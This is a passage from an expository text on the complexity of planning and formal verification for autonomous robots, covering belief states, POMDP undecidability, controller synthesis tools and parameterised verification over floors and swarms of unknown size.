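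With a limit on the number of actions, the problem becomes decidable. It is NP-complete in a deterministic environment, where a list of actions serves as a short certificate, and PSPACE-complete in a nondeterministic one. If the environment is also independent of its history, the problem is in P. It is then NL-complete for deterministic environments and P-complete for nondeterministic ones. (NL is a class inside P whose typical problem is finding a path through a graph that the input lists in full.)

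| Environment | Deterministic | Nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| States listed one by one, no history | NL-complete | P-complete |
| History-dependent, limited number of actions | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, no history | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

In each row, the designer needs one successful list of actions on the left and a response to every outcome on the right. How much harder the problem becomes from left to right depends on how the input describes the environment.

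History still matters when there are very few states and actions. Stewart shows that three states and two actions are enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete. The agent's two actions stand for "left" and "right", as do two of the states, so the history records a path through the computation of an alternating machine. The third state marks success. Even at this size, there are up to 6²⁰ histories of 20 actions, or about 3.7 · 10¹⁵.

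The smaller cases separate the two sources of difficulty. With one action and at least three states, the agent has no choice and only the environment's behaviour varies. The problem is then co-NP-complete, and a single bad run is a short proof that the answer is "no". With two states and at least two actions, the environment can only end the task or let it continue, so a fixed list of actions is enough and the problem is NP-complete. The problem reaches PSPACE only when the agent's choices and the environment's are combined. Apart from the trivial single-state case, the problem is in P only with two states and one action. The same classification holds for avoiding bad states. The number of visible states is therefore a poor guide to an environment's difficulty if its history also matters.

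### From searching to solving equations

When the probabilities are known, a checker can calculate how likely the robot is to dock. Suppose the lower door is locked and the robot keeps retrying the upper one. After each step, an open door stays open with probability 0.8 and swings shut with probability 0.2. A shut door opens with probability 0.5, stays shut with probability 0.4 and jams for good with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability of eventually docking from a given state:

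- x(north-east, open) = 1, because the robot goes straight through.
- x(north-east, jammed) = 0.
- x(north-east, shut) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.4 · x(north-east, shut) + 0.1 · 0, which gives 5/6.
- x(north-west, open) = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5/6 = 29/30.

A robot that tries the door once and then stops succeeds with probability 0.8. Without probabilities, this plan and one that works 29 times in 30 are both classed only as weak, so a search over the states cannot distinguish them.

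The checker must still search first for the states from which docking is impossible and set their values to zero. Otherwise the equation for the jammed door would be x = x, since the robot stays where it is, and every number satisfies that. With those values set, the remaining linear equations have exactly one solution.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that solving the equations takes polynomial time if the states are listed one by one. To find the best policy, a planner takes the maximum over the available actions in each equation and solves the equations by linear programming, also in polynomial time. Littman proved that if the states are described compactly, deciding whether some policy succeeds with a required probability is EXP-complete. Planning with probabilities is therefore in the same class as planning against an opponent, as long as the agent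 sees the whole state.

In practice, checking takes more memory, because the checker must store a number for each state instead of a one-bit label. For the 10 × 10 floor with 20 doors, 64-bit numbers take up 3.4 gigabytes instead of 52 megabytes. Checkers often approximate the solution by starting from zero and applying the equations repeatedly. For the robot at the shut door, the first five rounds give 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and 0.812, which are the probabilities of docking within one to five steps. A checker that stops too early underestimates the true probability, 5/6. Simulation can estimate the probability when even one number per state takes too much memory.

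The exact probabilities do not matter if the only question is whether the robot docks with probability 1. Suppose the door never jams and is open after each step with probability p. The probability x of docking from the shut door then satisfies x = p + (1 − p) · x, so x is 1 for every p above zero. Both Rintanen and Aminof et al. use this fact to search for strong cyclic plans instead of working with probabilities. The waiting time does depend on p. If p is 1/1000, the robot still docks with probability 1 but waits a thousand steps on average.

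## Observability: what hidden state adds

A planner can assign one action to each state if the robot sees every door. A robot that sees only its own cell has to act the same way in states that look alike, unless it can tell them apart from memory. The right action can therefore depend on everything the robot has done and observed so far. A belief state condenses that history into what the robot can infer about the current state. It is the set of states that are still possible or, if the model includes probabilities, a probability distribution over states.

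### How a belief changes

Rintanen's *Conditional Planning in the Discrete Belief Space* updates a set of states in two stages. The action replaces each state in the set with all its possible successors. The observation then removes every state in which the agent would have observed something else.

Suppose the robot is in the north-east cell of the small floor, the doors never move, and the robot doesn't know whether either door is open. Its belief contains four states, one for each door setting. If it pushes south, it reaches the dock in the two states where the upper door is open and stays where it is in the other two. If it then observes that it is still in the north-east cell, only the two states with the upper door shut remain, and the robot still doesn't know whether the lower door is open.

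Bayes' rule updates a distribution. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s is

b′(s) = Σᵣ b(r) · P(s, o | r, a) / P(o | b, a).

The sum runs over all states r in which the agent might have been, and P(s, o | r, a) is the probability that action a leads from r to s and produces observation o. Dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

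Now suppose the wheels slip one time in ten, and the upper door is open with probability 1/2. A push fails if the door is open and the wheels slip (probability 1/2 · 1/10 = 1/20) or if the door is shut (probability 1/2). After one failure, the robot's belief that the door is open falls to (1/20) / (11/20) = 1/11. After a second it is 1/101, and after t failures it is 1/(10ᵗ + 1). Every failed push produces a new distribution, so even this floor has infinitely many. The set of possible states never changes, because the wheels may have slipped every time.

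Sets are thus much easier to handle, but unreliable evidence has no effect on them. Rintanen notes that if the agent must reach its goal with certainty, an observation that may be wrong is no more useful than no observation.

### How many beliefs there are

A system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states. A set can include or omit each state, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ sets. Three hidden doors have eight states and 255 non-empty sets of states. Ten hidden doors have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets.

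The patrol robot's total is far below that number. Suppose it starts with no information about ten fixed doors and tests them one at a time on a dry floor. Each door is then known to be open, known to be shut, or unknown, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible beliefs about the doors. Combining these with the robot's position on a 10 × 10 floor gives at most 5.9 million belief states, compared with 102,400 actual combinations of cell and door setting.

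The sets that never occur are those that link doors, such as "exactly one of the first two doors is open". A different sensor could produce them, such as a lamp that lights when an even number of doors are open, which would link all ten. A draught that slams one of several doors out of the robot's sight would also link doors.

Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, define a simple case in which each fact is true, false or unknown, and the unknown facts are independent of each other. If the starting belief has this form and every action preserves it, planning without observations is PSPACE-complete instead of EXPSPACE-complete. Each belief then takes two bits per fact to store, and a plan over n facts never needs more than 3ⁿ steps, because any longer plan would repeat a belief.

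Planners can also avoid storing every set, because a plan that works for a set of states works for all its subsets. Rintanen's planner searches backwards from the goal and keeps only the largest sets for which it has a plan, grouped by what the agent observes in them. If ten observations have two such sets each, those 20 sets represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of one set per observation. This saves memory but takes more time, because finding a combination that extends the collection is NP-complete.

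### Why hidden state adds memory and branching adds alternation

The table below, from Rintanen's 2004 paper, shows the complexity of finding a plan that is certain to reach its goal when the problem has a compact description and several possible starting states. Each problem is complete for its listed class.

| What the agent observes | Deterministic actions | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
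| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

The top row shows the familiar change from guessing one run to handling every possible outcome. The lower rows require more memory because a search through states stores the current state in n bits, while a search through beliefs may need one bit for each of the 2ⁿ states. If the agent knows the starting state and all actions are deterministic, it always knows its current state, and both EXPSPACE entries in the left column drop to PSPACE.

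Could a cleverer method avoid storing beliefs? Rintanen's proof that it could not, in the worst case, can use the corridor of cupboard doors. Earlier, k cupboards served as a computer memory of k bits, and the description had one variable for each. Now let the corridor have 2²⁰ cupboards, about a million, with only 41 variables to describe them:

- 20 bits give the robot's position.
- 20 hidden bits select one cupboard at the start, which stays the same from then on.
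- One hidden bit gives the setting of the selected cupboard's door.

The robot observes nothing, so its plan must specify in advance whether each door it reads will be open or shut. If the plan is wrong when the robot is at the selected cupboard, it fails. An error about any other cupboard doesn't make that run fail, but it does cause a failure from another start, where that cupboard is the selected one. To succeed from every start, the plan must be right about all million doors, so the 41 variables serve as a million-bit memory.

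All the actions in this construction are deterministic, and the hidden choice never changes. Uncertainty about a fixed environment, such as a floor whose doors never move, can therefore be enough to raise the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. This increase does not depend on any unproved assumption, because PSPACE is known to be strictly smaller than EXPSPACE.

Without observations, nondeterminism adds no further complexity, because each action in the agent's fixed list turns one belief into exactly one other. With partial observations and deterministic actions, a plan can branch, but the observations only divide up the starting belief. The beliefs across all branches together never contain more states than the starting belief did, so a planner can store them in exponential memory. If actions are nondeterministic, beliefs can grow again on every branch. Planning then requires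 alternation with exponential memory, and alternating machines with exponential memory solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP. One algorithm achieves this bound by treating each belief as a state and running the labelling method for full observability on all 2^(2ⁿ) beliefs.

These results also apply to an agent that plans one action at a time. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, points out that a correct next action exists exactly when a complete plan does, so finding the first action is as hard as deciding whether there is a plan. Limiting the plan's length makes the problem easier. Haslum and Jonsson show that finding a plan of polynomial length without observations takes only polynomial memory, because the planner can write the plan down and follow each of its possible runs in turn.

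### Probabilities and undecidability

Sets of possible states are enough when the agent must succeed with certainty. To decide whether a robot can dock with probability at least 0.9, a planner needs probability distributions over those states, of which there may be infinitely many. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can compute or approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Even if the probability is sure to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always tell which.

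The problem remains undecidable without observations. Rintanen explains that this is because a longer list of actions may always succeed more often, and the required probability sets no upper limit on the length to try. The difficulty does not depend on a large state space, since for one fixed system with seven states and five actions, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting distribution.

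The slipping robot helps explain the difficulty. Its belief after t failed pushes is 1/(10ᵗ + 1), which determines t. A distribution over a few states can therefore act as a counter with no upper limit, and questions about machines with unlimited memory are often undecidable.

A limit on the number of steps makes the set of reachable beliefs finite, but it also changes the question from whether the robot ever docks to whether it docks in time. With five actions and two observations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, but a depth-first search stores only one at a time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas the fully observed versions are P-complete. These results apply to descriptions that list the states one by one. For a compact description and an exponentially long horizon, the partially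 observed problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

Fijalkow and colleagues report that, for unlimited runs, it is decidable whether a policy can reach a target with probability 1, and that the best probability of staying safe forever can be approximated in every POMDP. Whether that probability exceeds an exact threshold is still undecidable, but Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Their proof uses the beliefs from which some policy is certain to keep the agent safe. A run that never reaches such a belief ends in a bad state with probability 1. A controller can therefore imitate the original policy for a large but finite number of steps, switching to a policy that guarantees safety as soon as it reaches such a belief. A search through increasingly large controllers will find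 one that exceeds the threshold if one exists, and otherwise run forever.

The patrol robot with fixed doors is also an exception to the impossibility of approximation. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The robot meets this condition because it sees which cell it ends up in, even if its wheels slip, and the doors stay as they were. Once it knows the whole state, it will always know the state. For this class, their algorithm approximates the best probability of reaching a target to any required precision, even though there may be infinitely many beliefs. The guarantee no longer applies if an unseen draught can move the doors.

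*Revelations* (2024) covers systems that lose information but keep regaining it, as when a robot regularly passes a panel that displays every door. For several classes of these systems, questions about success with probability 1 can be answered using a finite model in which each state is a set of states the system might be in.

### Checking a given controller

All these results concern finding a policy, so they do not imply that hidden state makes verification explode. The retrying controller never sees a door, yet checking it took one pass over 32 states. The robot does not know which of those states it is in, but the model checker works with the full state and does not have to track a belief state.

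For a 10 × 10 floor with ten doors and a controller with four memory states, the product of environment and controller has up to 409,600 states, whether or not the robot can see the doors. Partial observability only restricts the controller, which must choose the same action in any two product states with the same observation and memory state. In a stochastic environment the product is a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no remaining choices. Chakraborty and colleagues use the fact that checking the chain's safety takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller, although deciding whether a good enough controller exists is undecidable.

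Hidden state can still indirectly increase the computation needed for verification, because an agent that sees less may need more memory. A controller that remembers the result of every test of ten doors has 59,049 memory states. Not every combination of memory and door settings can occur, since a door the robot has found open is open. Each door is either open or shut, and either tested or untested, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or 105 million states when the robot's position is included. That is 256 times as many as for a controller that has four memory states.

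Checking properties about knowledge requires more than the product. One example is the requirement that the robot always knows, when it docks, whether the fire door is shut. This cannot be checked from a single run, because what the robot knows depends on which other runs would have looked the same to it.

The check takes little computation if "knows" means what follows from the controller's current memory and observation. The checker can group the reachable product states by memory and observation, and the robot knows the fire door's setting if it is the same in every state of the group. If "knows" means what an ideal observer could infer from the whole history, the general method has to track a belief alongside the actual state, so the number of sets is exponential again.

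### Comparing pairs of runs

Some questions about what an ideal observer can infer can be answered without modelling the observer's beliefs. A system is diagnosable if such an observer can always infer a particular fact, such as whether a valve has failed, from the commands and sensor readings. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* describes a test that searches for a critical pair, two runs that have the same commands and readings but differ on that fact. The system is diagnosable exactly if no such pair exists.

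The checker finds a critical pair by solving an ordinary reachability problem on a twin model, which contains two copies of the system. Both copies receive the same commands, and the search discards any step after which their readings differ. If the search reaches a state in which the valve has failed in one copy and works in the other, the path to that state is a critical pair.

On the small floor, we might ask whether the robot knows, by the time it docks, if the upper door is open. The upper door is open in one copy and shut in the other, and the lower door is open in both. If the robot goes east and pushes south on a dry floor, it reaches the dock in one copy and stays put in the other, so the search abandons this pair. If it goes south and then east, it docks in both copies after identical observations, which makes this a critical pair because the robot has docked without knowing whether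 the upper door is open.

A system with N states has N² pairs of states but 2ᴺ sets of states. Ten doors that can each be open or closed have 1,024 settings, which form about a million pairs but about 10³⁰⁸ sets. When variables describe the system compactly, the twin model only doubles the number of variables, so checking it stays in PSPACE. Pecheur reports that the model checker NuSMV solved several such problems within seconds for large models of space transport systems. The models came from Livingstone, a NASA program for diagnosing spacecraft faults that was part of the software controlling the Deep Space One probe in 1999.

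Pairs of states are enough here because if an agent doesn't know a yes-or-no fact, that fact must be true in one possible state and false in another. Choosing a safe action can require considering more than two states together. Suppose there are three possible door settings and three actions, and each action is unsafe in a different setting because it leads to the stairs. For any two settings, some action is safe in both, but no action is safe in all three. A planner that compared only pairs would miss this, so synthesis needs the whole belief.

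### Bounded memory and belief cut-offs

A planner can keep the search for a policy finite by limiting the controller's memory. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that finding a deterministic controller of fixed size is NP-complete when the POMDP's states are listed one by one. The controller serves as the certificate, since its product with the POMDP can be checked in polynomial time. A tool can search for such a controller by making one copy of the POMDP for each memory state and looking for a memoryless policy on the enlarged model.

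If this search fails, a larger controller may still succeed, as the retrying controller does on the small floor.

The alternative is to explore beliefs from the starting one up to some limit and estimate the rest. For each belief where exploration stops, the tool substitutes a value that is certainly too low or too high, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) takes its initial lower bounds from policies that ignore all observations, and its initial upper bounds from the values the agent could achieve if it saw the whole state.

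Suppose the slipping robot is in the north-east cell, the lower door is locked, and the upper door is open with probability 1/2. The robot docks with probability 0.45 on the first push and 0.045 on the second, or 0.495 in total. If exploration stops there, the robot is still outside with probability 0.505, and in that case it believes the upper door is open with probability 1/101.

- Counting all the remaining runs as failures gives a lower bound of 0.495.
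- Counting them all as successes gives an upper bound of 1.
- A robot that could see the door would still dock with probability 1/101, which gives a much better upper bound of 0.495 + 0.505 · 1/101 = 0.5.

The last bound equals the true value because seeing the door would not help the robot get through it. The bound is much too high when seeing the hidden state would help. For example, if one of two identical-looking lifts leads to the dock and the other to the stairs, a robot that knows which is which always docks, while a robot that can't tell them apart docks only half the time.

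Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, can also clip beliefs, which means replacing a belief with a similar one and correcting the bound for the difference. The technique comes from *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022). In the example, treating the door as certainly shut after two failed pushes would end the infinite sequence of beliefs and lower the result by only 0.005. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that PRISM instead estimates values on a regular grid of beliefs, which users can make finer if the bounds are too far apart. Both tools give sound bounds, but the bounds are not guaranteed to converge, because the theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon rules out any method that would always make them converge.

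The two approaches can work together. *Search and Explore* (2023) extracts a finite-state controller from a belief exploration with cut-offs, if a finite controller could achieve the values used at the cut-offs. The product check can then confirm the result.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared Storm's belief exploration with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and with their own tool, CPLUS. CPLUS queries a planner based on random sampling for the action to take after various histories, and generalises the answers into a controller. Storm then checks whether the controller is safe enough. If it is not, CPLUS uses the runs that went wrong to choose where to query the planner again.

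In a small example, a robot must stay on a grid and avoid bad cells with probability above 0.7, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The first controller always moves right, so the robot leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The second controller has four memory states and keeps the robot safe with probability 0.729. This figure comes from the product check, so it remains valid even if the sampling planner's recommendations are poor.

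The table shows some of the results. PAYNT and CPLUS had 600 seconds to find a controller that exceeds the required probability, while Storm calculated the best value it could guarantee. The first two rows cover five random grids each.

| Task | Required | Storm | PAYNT | CPLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes, 5 × 5 grid | 0.5 | 0, after 17.8 million beliefs | all five, 0.004 s | all five, 4.8 s |
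| Avoid holes, 20 × 20 grid | 0.5 | 0, after 3.2 million beliefs | four of five, 0.01 s | none of five |
| Go right 50 times, then down | 0.99 | 1.00, 1 s | none found | 53 memory states, 139 s |
| Guess which of 5 cards is missing | 0.5 | 0.85, 8 s | none found | 118 memory states, 45 s |
| Guess which of 5 cards is duplicated | 0.5 | 0.51, 93 s | none found | none found |

Storm's lower bounds of zero are correct but useless. The robot has to avoid holes forever, so its runs eventually pass the point where Storm stopped exploring, and Storm had no policy beyond that point that it could guarantee to be safe. PAYNT solved nearly all the same grids almost instantly because a controller with a single memory state was enough. In the corridor, the robot cannot tell the cells apart and has to count its steps. This environment has only 154 states, but PAYNT found no controller in ten minutes because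 the number of candidate controllers grows exponentially with the size of their memory.

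## Environments of unbounded size

A company that sells the patrol robot does not know its customers' buildings, so it wants to claim that the robot works on floors of every size. No number of separate model checks can establish this, because each check covers one floor. The company needs to solve the parameterised verification problem, where the parameter is the environment. Rubin (2015), in *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments*, states it as follows: given some robots, a task and a set of graphs, decide whether the robots achieve the task on every graph in the set. Each graph is a floor plan whose vertices are cells and whose edges lead to neighbouring cells and carry labels such as "north". The set is usually infinite. A typical task is to visit every cell and then halt, or, for several robots, to meet in one cell.

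A finite-state controller cannot store coordinates that grow without limit, so a robot that must work on floors of every size cannot rely on knowing which cell it occupies. In the proof below, the robot senses only whether a wall is next to its cell.

### Two coordinates as two counters

No algorithm solves this problem in general, even for one robot on empty square floors. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments*, prove this using a two-counter machine, which is a program with two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Its commands can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is zero, and one command halts the program.

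Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such a program can carry out any computation. One counter holds the computer's entire memory, coded as a single huge number. The program changes the memory by multiplying or dividing that number by small constants, using the other counter as scratch space. To double the number, for example, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second until the first is zero.

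The proof turns any two-counter program into a robot:

1. The robot has one memory state for each line of the program, a few for getting started, and one called "overflow".
2. It drives to the south-west corner, where both counters are zero. From then on, its distance from the west wall is the value of one counter and its distance from the south wall is the value of the other.
3. To add 1, it moves one cell east or north. To subtract 1, it moves one cell west or south. To test for zero, it senses whether it is at the west or south wall.
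4. If it has to add 1 but the east or north wall is in the way, it enters the overflow state and stops for good.
5. If the program reaches its halting line, the robot enters the corresponding memory state, "halt".

Doubling the number 3 takes the robot from (3, 0) to (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6). On a floor with n cells per side, the robot follows the program correctly as long as neither counter exceeds n − 1. A program that halts takes finitely many steps, so its counters have some largest value, and the robot enters "halt" on every floor big enough to hold that value. If the program never halts, the robot doesn't enter "halt" on any floor.

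The statement "on every floor, the robot never enters its halt state" is therefore true exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could check this statement for every robot would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. According to Aminof and colleagues, a small change to the proof gives the same result for any non-trivial task.

This proof shows that unlimited size alone makes the problem undecidable. The robot is deterministic and can observe everything relevant, and the floors have no doors or obstacles. Each floor is easy to check on its own, since it has n² · m states with one successor each.

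A checker that tries floors with sides of 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a failure if there is one, but if the robot is correct, the checker will run forever without confirming it.

### From N to N + 1

A robot that passes the check on every floor up to 1,000 × 1,000 can still fail on a larger one, even if its controller is small. For example, a controller can drive the robot to the south-west corner, move it one step east, double its distance from the wall ten times as described above, and then raise an alarm. Each doubling needs three memory states, one for each step of the loop, so the whole controller has about 35. The last doubling takes the robot 1,024 cells from the wall, so it behaves well on every floor with up to 1,024 cells per side and raises the alarm on every larger one. With thirty more memory states for another ten doublings, the smallest floor on which it fails has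 1,048,577 cells per side.

Controllers with more complicated loops can first fail at much larger side lengths. No program can calculate, from the number of memory states alone, a side length at which it is safe to stop checking. If one could, a checker could simply try all floors up to that length, which would again solve the halting problem.

Real buildings are finite, so the company could promise that the robot works on floors with up to 1,000 cells per side. This makes the family finite and the problem decidable. Checking every floor is practical if the floors are empty, because the 35-state controller has fewer than 12 billion states on all 1,000 floors together. It becomes impractical when the floors have inner walls. A 10 × 10 floor has 180 places where a wall could separate two cells, which allows 2¹⁸⁰ floor plans, or about 1.5 · 10⁵⁴. To cover that many plans, a checker must reason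 about many of them at once. The undecidability proof shows that no such method can work for every robot and every size, so each method has to rely on some restriction on the robots or the floors.

Customers also have to stay within the limit, because a robot with a guarantee for up to 1,024 cells per side may fail in a building with 1,025.

The proof assumes that a robot moves exactly one cell at a time, which real robots do not do. Aminof and colleagues remark that the proof can be adapted to a robot that knows its absolute position with some error, as from GPS. They leave open whether it also works for a robot that has no global positioning and measures its own steps with some error, so verification might be easier for such a robot.

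### One robot on lines, rings and trees

A single robot in a corridor is much easier to analyse, because any stretch of the corridor can affect it in only finitely many ways. A robot that enters a stretch from one side in some memory state either leaves from one side or the other in some memory state, stays inside forever, or raises an alarm. A table can list the result for each combination of entry side and memory state. If there are m memory states apart from the alarm, the table has 2m rows with 2m + 2 possible results in each, so there are at most (2m + 2)²ᵐ different tables, which is 1,296 for m = 2.

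The table for a stretch of N + 1 cells follows from the table for N cells and the controller's behaviour in the added cell. A checker can therefore calculate the tables for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on until one recurs, which happens within the first 1,297 lengths if m = 2. After that, the tables repeat in a cycle. If the robot starts at the west end and no corridor up to the length at which a table first recurs leads to an alarm, then no longer corridor will lead to one either. The step from N to N + 1 is valid here, although it is unjustified on a grid.

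The same method works for trees, because a branch connects to the rest of the tree at a single point. On a grid, the robot can enter a block of n × n cells at about 4n places, so the tables grow with the block and are not guaranteed to repeat.

Rubin's general method uses logic instead of tables. It rests on two classical theorems:

- By Kleene's theorem, every finite-state controller corresponds to a regular expression, which builds up all the controller's possible sequences of moves and tests from single steps, using only "or", "then" and "repeat".
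- By Courcelle's theorem, an algorithm can decide whether a sentence of monadic second-order logic is true in every graph of certain infinite sets. This logic can make statements about cells and about sets of cells. The sets of graphs include all lines, all rings and all trees, but not all grids.

Rubin translates the regular expression into the logic. A single step east from cell x to cell y becomes "an edge labelled east leads from x to y". A formula can't list an unlimited number of steps, so Rubin expresses repetition by requiring that y belong to every set of cells that contains x and that the robot cannot leave by carrying out the repeated steps. The result is a formula about the floor plan alone, and Courcelle's algorithm decides whether it is true of every plan in the set.

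The method covers useful controllers such as Rubin's example of the rotor robot, which enters a junction by exit i and leaves by exit i + 1, or by exit 1 if i was the last. This rule takes the robot through the whole of any tree. Researchers had long known this, though the proof had no clear original source. The algorithm could prove it automatically for any fixed limit on the number of exits per junction.

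The general algorithm's running time may exceed every fixed-height tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) in the size of the controller, even for corridors whose cells carry one of two labels. Specialised methods are faster. Verifying that a deterministic robot visits every node of a tree and then halts is EXP-complete, as is finding a policy on a single compactly described floor with uncertain outcomes.

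### Two robots in a corridor

With a second robot, verification is undecidable even in a corridor. Each robot's distance from the end of the corridor serves as a counter, so together the two can imitate a single robot on a square floor. They only need to sense when either of them is at an end. The tables no longer help, because what happens to one robot inside a stretch of corridor can depend on where the other is at that moment. The logical translation also fails, because describing repeated moves by two robots requires sets of pairs of cells, and monadic second-order logic only has sets of single cells.

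Allowing a single robot to change its surroundings has the same effect. The corridor of cupboard doors served earlier as a computer memory of k bits. If the corridor's length is unknown and can be arbitrarily large, it can serve as the unlimited tape of a Turing machine, so whether the robot ever reaches the stairs becomes undecidable.

*Verification of agent navigation in partially-known environments* (Aminof, Murano and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that decides the verification problem for several agents under two conditions. The set of environments must exclude grids, and there must be a limit on how often an agent senses another's position or communicates its own state. If either condition is dropped, the problem is undecidable again, even for agents with very weak sensors.

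### Navigating by landmarks

Excluding grids rules out most buildings. The 2016 paper keeps the grids and restricts the robot's movements instead. It starts with the example of a visitor who wants to walk from Grand Central Station to Carnegie Hall using a rough map. The map shows which landmarks lie north or west of others, but no distances. The visitor can follow instructions such as "walk west until you reach Times Square" but not "walk 340 metres west".

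In the formal model, the floor can have any size and contains at most a fixed number of rectangular obstacles, each of any size and in any position. Agents can compare their positions with walls, with corners of obstacles and with each other. They can drop a fixed number of beacons to mark places and return to them later, but they cannot move by an exact number of cells. Under these restrictions, an algorithm can decide whether several agents achieve their task on every such floor, and the problem is in PSPACE.

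This is because only the order of the coordinates matters, not their values. Suppose there is one obstacle and it does not touch the outer walls. From west to east, the robot can be at the west wall, between the wall and the obstacle, level with the obstacle's western edge, between its two edges, level with its eastern edge, between the obstacle and the east wall, or at the east wall. There are seven such positions from west to east and another seven from south to north. Of the 49 combinations, one lies inside the obstacle, so there are 48 relative positions, whether the floor is ten cells wide or ten million.

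The algorithm describes all possible runs on all permitted floors in one formula of constraint LTL, a version of linear temporal logic that can also compare numbers. It then tests whether any of these runs violates the task. Every floor is finite, so the test has to exclude runs in which the robot keeps moving east for ever without reaching the wall. Tracking the 48 positions alone would allow such runs.

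In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the patrol robot, a guard has to walk along every side of every obstacle to check that the doors are locked. It drops a beacon at the west wall and walks east, going once around each obstacle in its way and using the beacon to find its row again. At the east wall it turns back to the beacon, moves north until it is level with the next obstacle, and repeats. The guard needs one beacon and a controller whose size grows in proportion to the number of obstacles. The algorithm can check the controller for all floors with that many obstacles.

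Aminof and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for one agent on a single floor without obstacles. Verification across infinitely many floors is therefore in the same worst-case complexity class as verification on one.

Both restrictions are necessary. A robot that can move by exactly one cell can use its coordinates as counters, and if the number of obstacles is unlimited, it can count obstacles instead. In a city with a regular pattern of blocks, the number of blocks to the west serves as one counter and the number to the south as the other. The robot adds 1 to a counter by walking to the corresponding corner of the next block. The blocks and streets can vary in width, as long as they line up. An office floor with long rows of identical desks has the same structure.

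### Cutoffs for an unknown number of agents

The number of agents can also be the parameter, as in a robot swarm or an auction open to any number of bidders. Verifying a system with ten agents does not show that it is correct with eleven, because an additional agent may interfere with the others in unpredictable ways (Kouvaros, 2015, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*). Some systems have a cutoff, a size such that correctness up to that size implies correctness at every size. If a checker can find the cutoff, a finite number of ordinary model checks is enough to decide whether the system is correct at every size.

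Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions. "Each robot stays off the stairs" mentions one robot, so checking a system with one robot is enough. "No two robots are ever at the dock together" mentions two, so checking a system with two robots is enough.

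The theorem requires all agents to be copies of one template. Each action is either private (one agent performs it alone) or joint (all agents perform it at the same time). An agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. The properties must concern all possible runs and must not use the operator "in the next step", which could be used to count the agents.

To see why two robots are enough for a property about two, compare them with a group of a hundred:

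- Take any run of the hundred robots and delete robots 3 to 100. What remains is a possible run of two robots, because neither of them depended on the deleted ones. If the hundred can violate the property, so can the two.
- Take any run of two robots and add 98 that imitate robot 1, repeating each of its private actions immediately afterwards. They are then ready for a joint action whenever robot 1 is, so they never hold up the others. If the two can violate the property, so can the hundred.

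The imitators' extra steps make the run longer, but robots 1 and 2 do not change during these steps, and the delay does not affect whether a formula without "in the next step" is true. Since all the robots are identical, the checker can use any two of them.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the theorem to robots that each move along their own track. A robot starts at position 0 and has a sensor that can be wrong by one position in either direction. It should stop at position 2, 3 or 4, so it halts as soon as its sensor shows 3 or more. The sensor can first show 3 at position 2 and must show at least 3 by position 4, so the robot always stops in the right place. This property concerns one robot, so the cutoff is 1.

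A more complicated property is that whenever one robot has halted, it knows that every other robot is between positions 2 and 4. The cutoff is 2, and the system with two robots has 201 states. The model checker MCMAS-P confirmed the property in less than 0.1 seconds, which proves it for any number of robots. An ordinary check took 18 seconds for 30 robots (1.3 · 10²⁷ states), and more than 14 minutes and 60 gigabytes of memory for 60 robots (3.6 · 10⁵⁷ states). The checker handled this many states by representing whole sets of them with compact formulas, but it could not build the model for 90 robots within an hour. Even a successful check of 90 robots would not have proved the property for 91.

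The theorem does not apply to the swarm algorithm that Dixon and colleagues checked, because each robot in the swarm reacts to the number of neighbours in range, whereas the robots on the tracks do not influence each other apart from moving in step. The swarm algorithm passed every test with two robots and failed every test with three. The requirement that no robot stays disconnected for ever refers to a single robot, so applying the theorem anyway would have set the cutoff at 1 and led to the false conclusion that the algorithm was correct.

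Kouvaros later developed procedures for wider classes of agents, including ones that interact with a shared environment. One procedure, for agents that all act at once, is sound and complete. The general procedure for agents that take turns is sound but incomplete, which means that any cutoff it finds is correct but it may fail to find one. Another approach, counter abstraction, records how many agents are in each state but not which ones.

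### Proof by induction over size

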